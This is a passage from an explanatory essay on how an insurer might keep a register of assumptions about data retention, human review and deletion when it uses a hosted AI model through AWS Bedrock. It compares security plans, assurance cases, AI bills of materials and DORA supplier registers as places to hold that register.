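| AWS changes its Service Terms, retention page or abuse-detection page | Retention, human review, deletion, legal orders |
| The list of modes that Opus allows changes | Retention, loss of service |
| Anthropic changes its list of models with special retention rules | Retention, human review |
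| The weekly test results shift | Base weights, model version |
| A host announces or corrects an incident | Isolation, and any entry for the affected store |
| A new audit report arrives | Isolation, deletion |
| Someone proposes a new model, host or region | All of them |

A script can save a copy of each page every day and alert the owner when the text changes. It should monitor the pages themselves, because AWS left the new retention rules out of its list of important changes. Anthropic added to its list of models on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November. Its criteria concern what a model can do, so it could in principle add an older model.

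### Where the register can live

Many organisations already keep documents that could hold some of these entries. For example, a system security plan, which suppliers write to get FedRAMP approval, defines a system's boundary and describes how the organisation carries out each required control. It has room for owners, settings and inherited controls. But it is organised by control, so a claim like "an order would find no letters" has no obvious place, and the entry for an inherited control may give little more than the provider's name.

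An assurance case is an argument, often drawn as a diagram, that leads from evidence to a claim such as "the assistant keeps letters confidential". It can mark assumptions explicitly and show which conclusions depend on them, which is hard to do well in a spreadsheet. Analysts also record "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumption and severity, and keeping the rationale even for defeaters the team dismisses. The insurer could turn every "false if" cell into a defeater. However, an assurance case doesn't normally require a fallback or name the person on call to act if an assumption fails.

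A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary version for AI with 50 elements, including each model's name, version, producer and hash. An author who doesn't have the model file should enter the hash as "unknown", as the insurer would have to for Opus. The element closest to retention describes how the system uses data and may link to documentation about logging. No element covers how long a host keeps prompts, which of its staff can read them or what the customer assumes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) acknowledges in its general guidance that AI and cloud services may need additional elements.

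The insurer already has to keep the fourth document, a register of its technology suppliers, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires one from financial companies, including insurers. The EU's templates have fields for where a supplier stores and processes data, how sensitive the data is, how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the company has an exit plan. For important functions, they also cover subcontractors, ranked by their distance from the company in the supply chain. The register suits the insurer's entries on region and loss of service much better than the other formats do.

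DORA's register also has a column for the date of the last audit. Only audits by the company itself, by a group of the supplier's customers or by an auditor the company appointed count. An insurer that had read only AWS's SOC 2 report would have to enter 9999-12-31, the code for no audit.

But the register records little about what a supplier does with the data. One column records whether the service stores data, as a yes or no, and no column covers retention periods or human reviewers. It's also unclear whether Anthropic counts as a subcontractor when it delivers a model to AWS and can't reach the running copy. The insurer would be wise to list Anthropic, because AWS cut off Fable at Anthropic's request. The European Union lets companies add information in any format they choose, so the insurer could attach its assumptions to the supplier's entry instead of keeping two unconnected registers.

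### If the customer can't negotiate

A sceptic could object that the insurer's register won't change what AWS does. A medium-sized insurer can't rewrite Bedrock's terms, send its own auditors into a data centre or make Anthropic change a retention rule. On this view, the register is a detailed list of things the insurer can't change.

That's partly right. The insurer can't improve the evidence for several entries, including the one on human review, so its only choices are to accept them or stop using the service. But nine of the ten entries have a fallback that doesn't need AWS's permission. The insurer can also remove names, block a setting or turn down a new model without negotiating with anyone.

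Customers with more power have changed the terms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards less than three months after it began requiring retention. Anthropic says it heard objections including that outsiders shouldn't review privileged legal material, and that adding another company to handle data means notifying customers and updating contracts. Each would make a good register entry. But Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important, so this is also good evidence for the sceptic. A smaller insurer benefits only if it meets the eligibility rules that came out of those talks.

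Small companies' paperwork can have an effect when a regulator collects it. To decide which technology suppliers were critical, EU supervisors first gathered data from financial companies' DORA registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and can now supervise them directly (Insurance Journal, 2025), which no single insurer could have arranged. However, the law required those registers. The regulators were also mainly worried about an outage at a supplier that many banks use, so they may never check whether Bedrock deletes a medical letter.

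A neat register can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The insurer should leave "no way" and "none" visible in the register, and have a named executive sign the entries it has decided to accept. If the register has never led anyone to change a design, refuse a model or stop sending some data, the insurer is probably keeping it only to satisfy the auditor.
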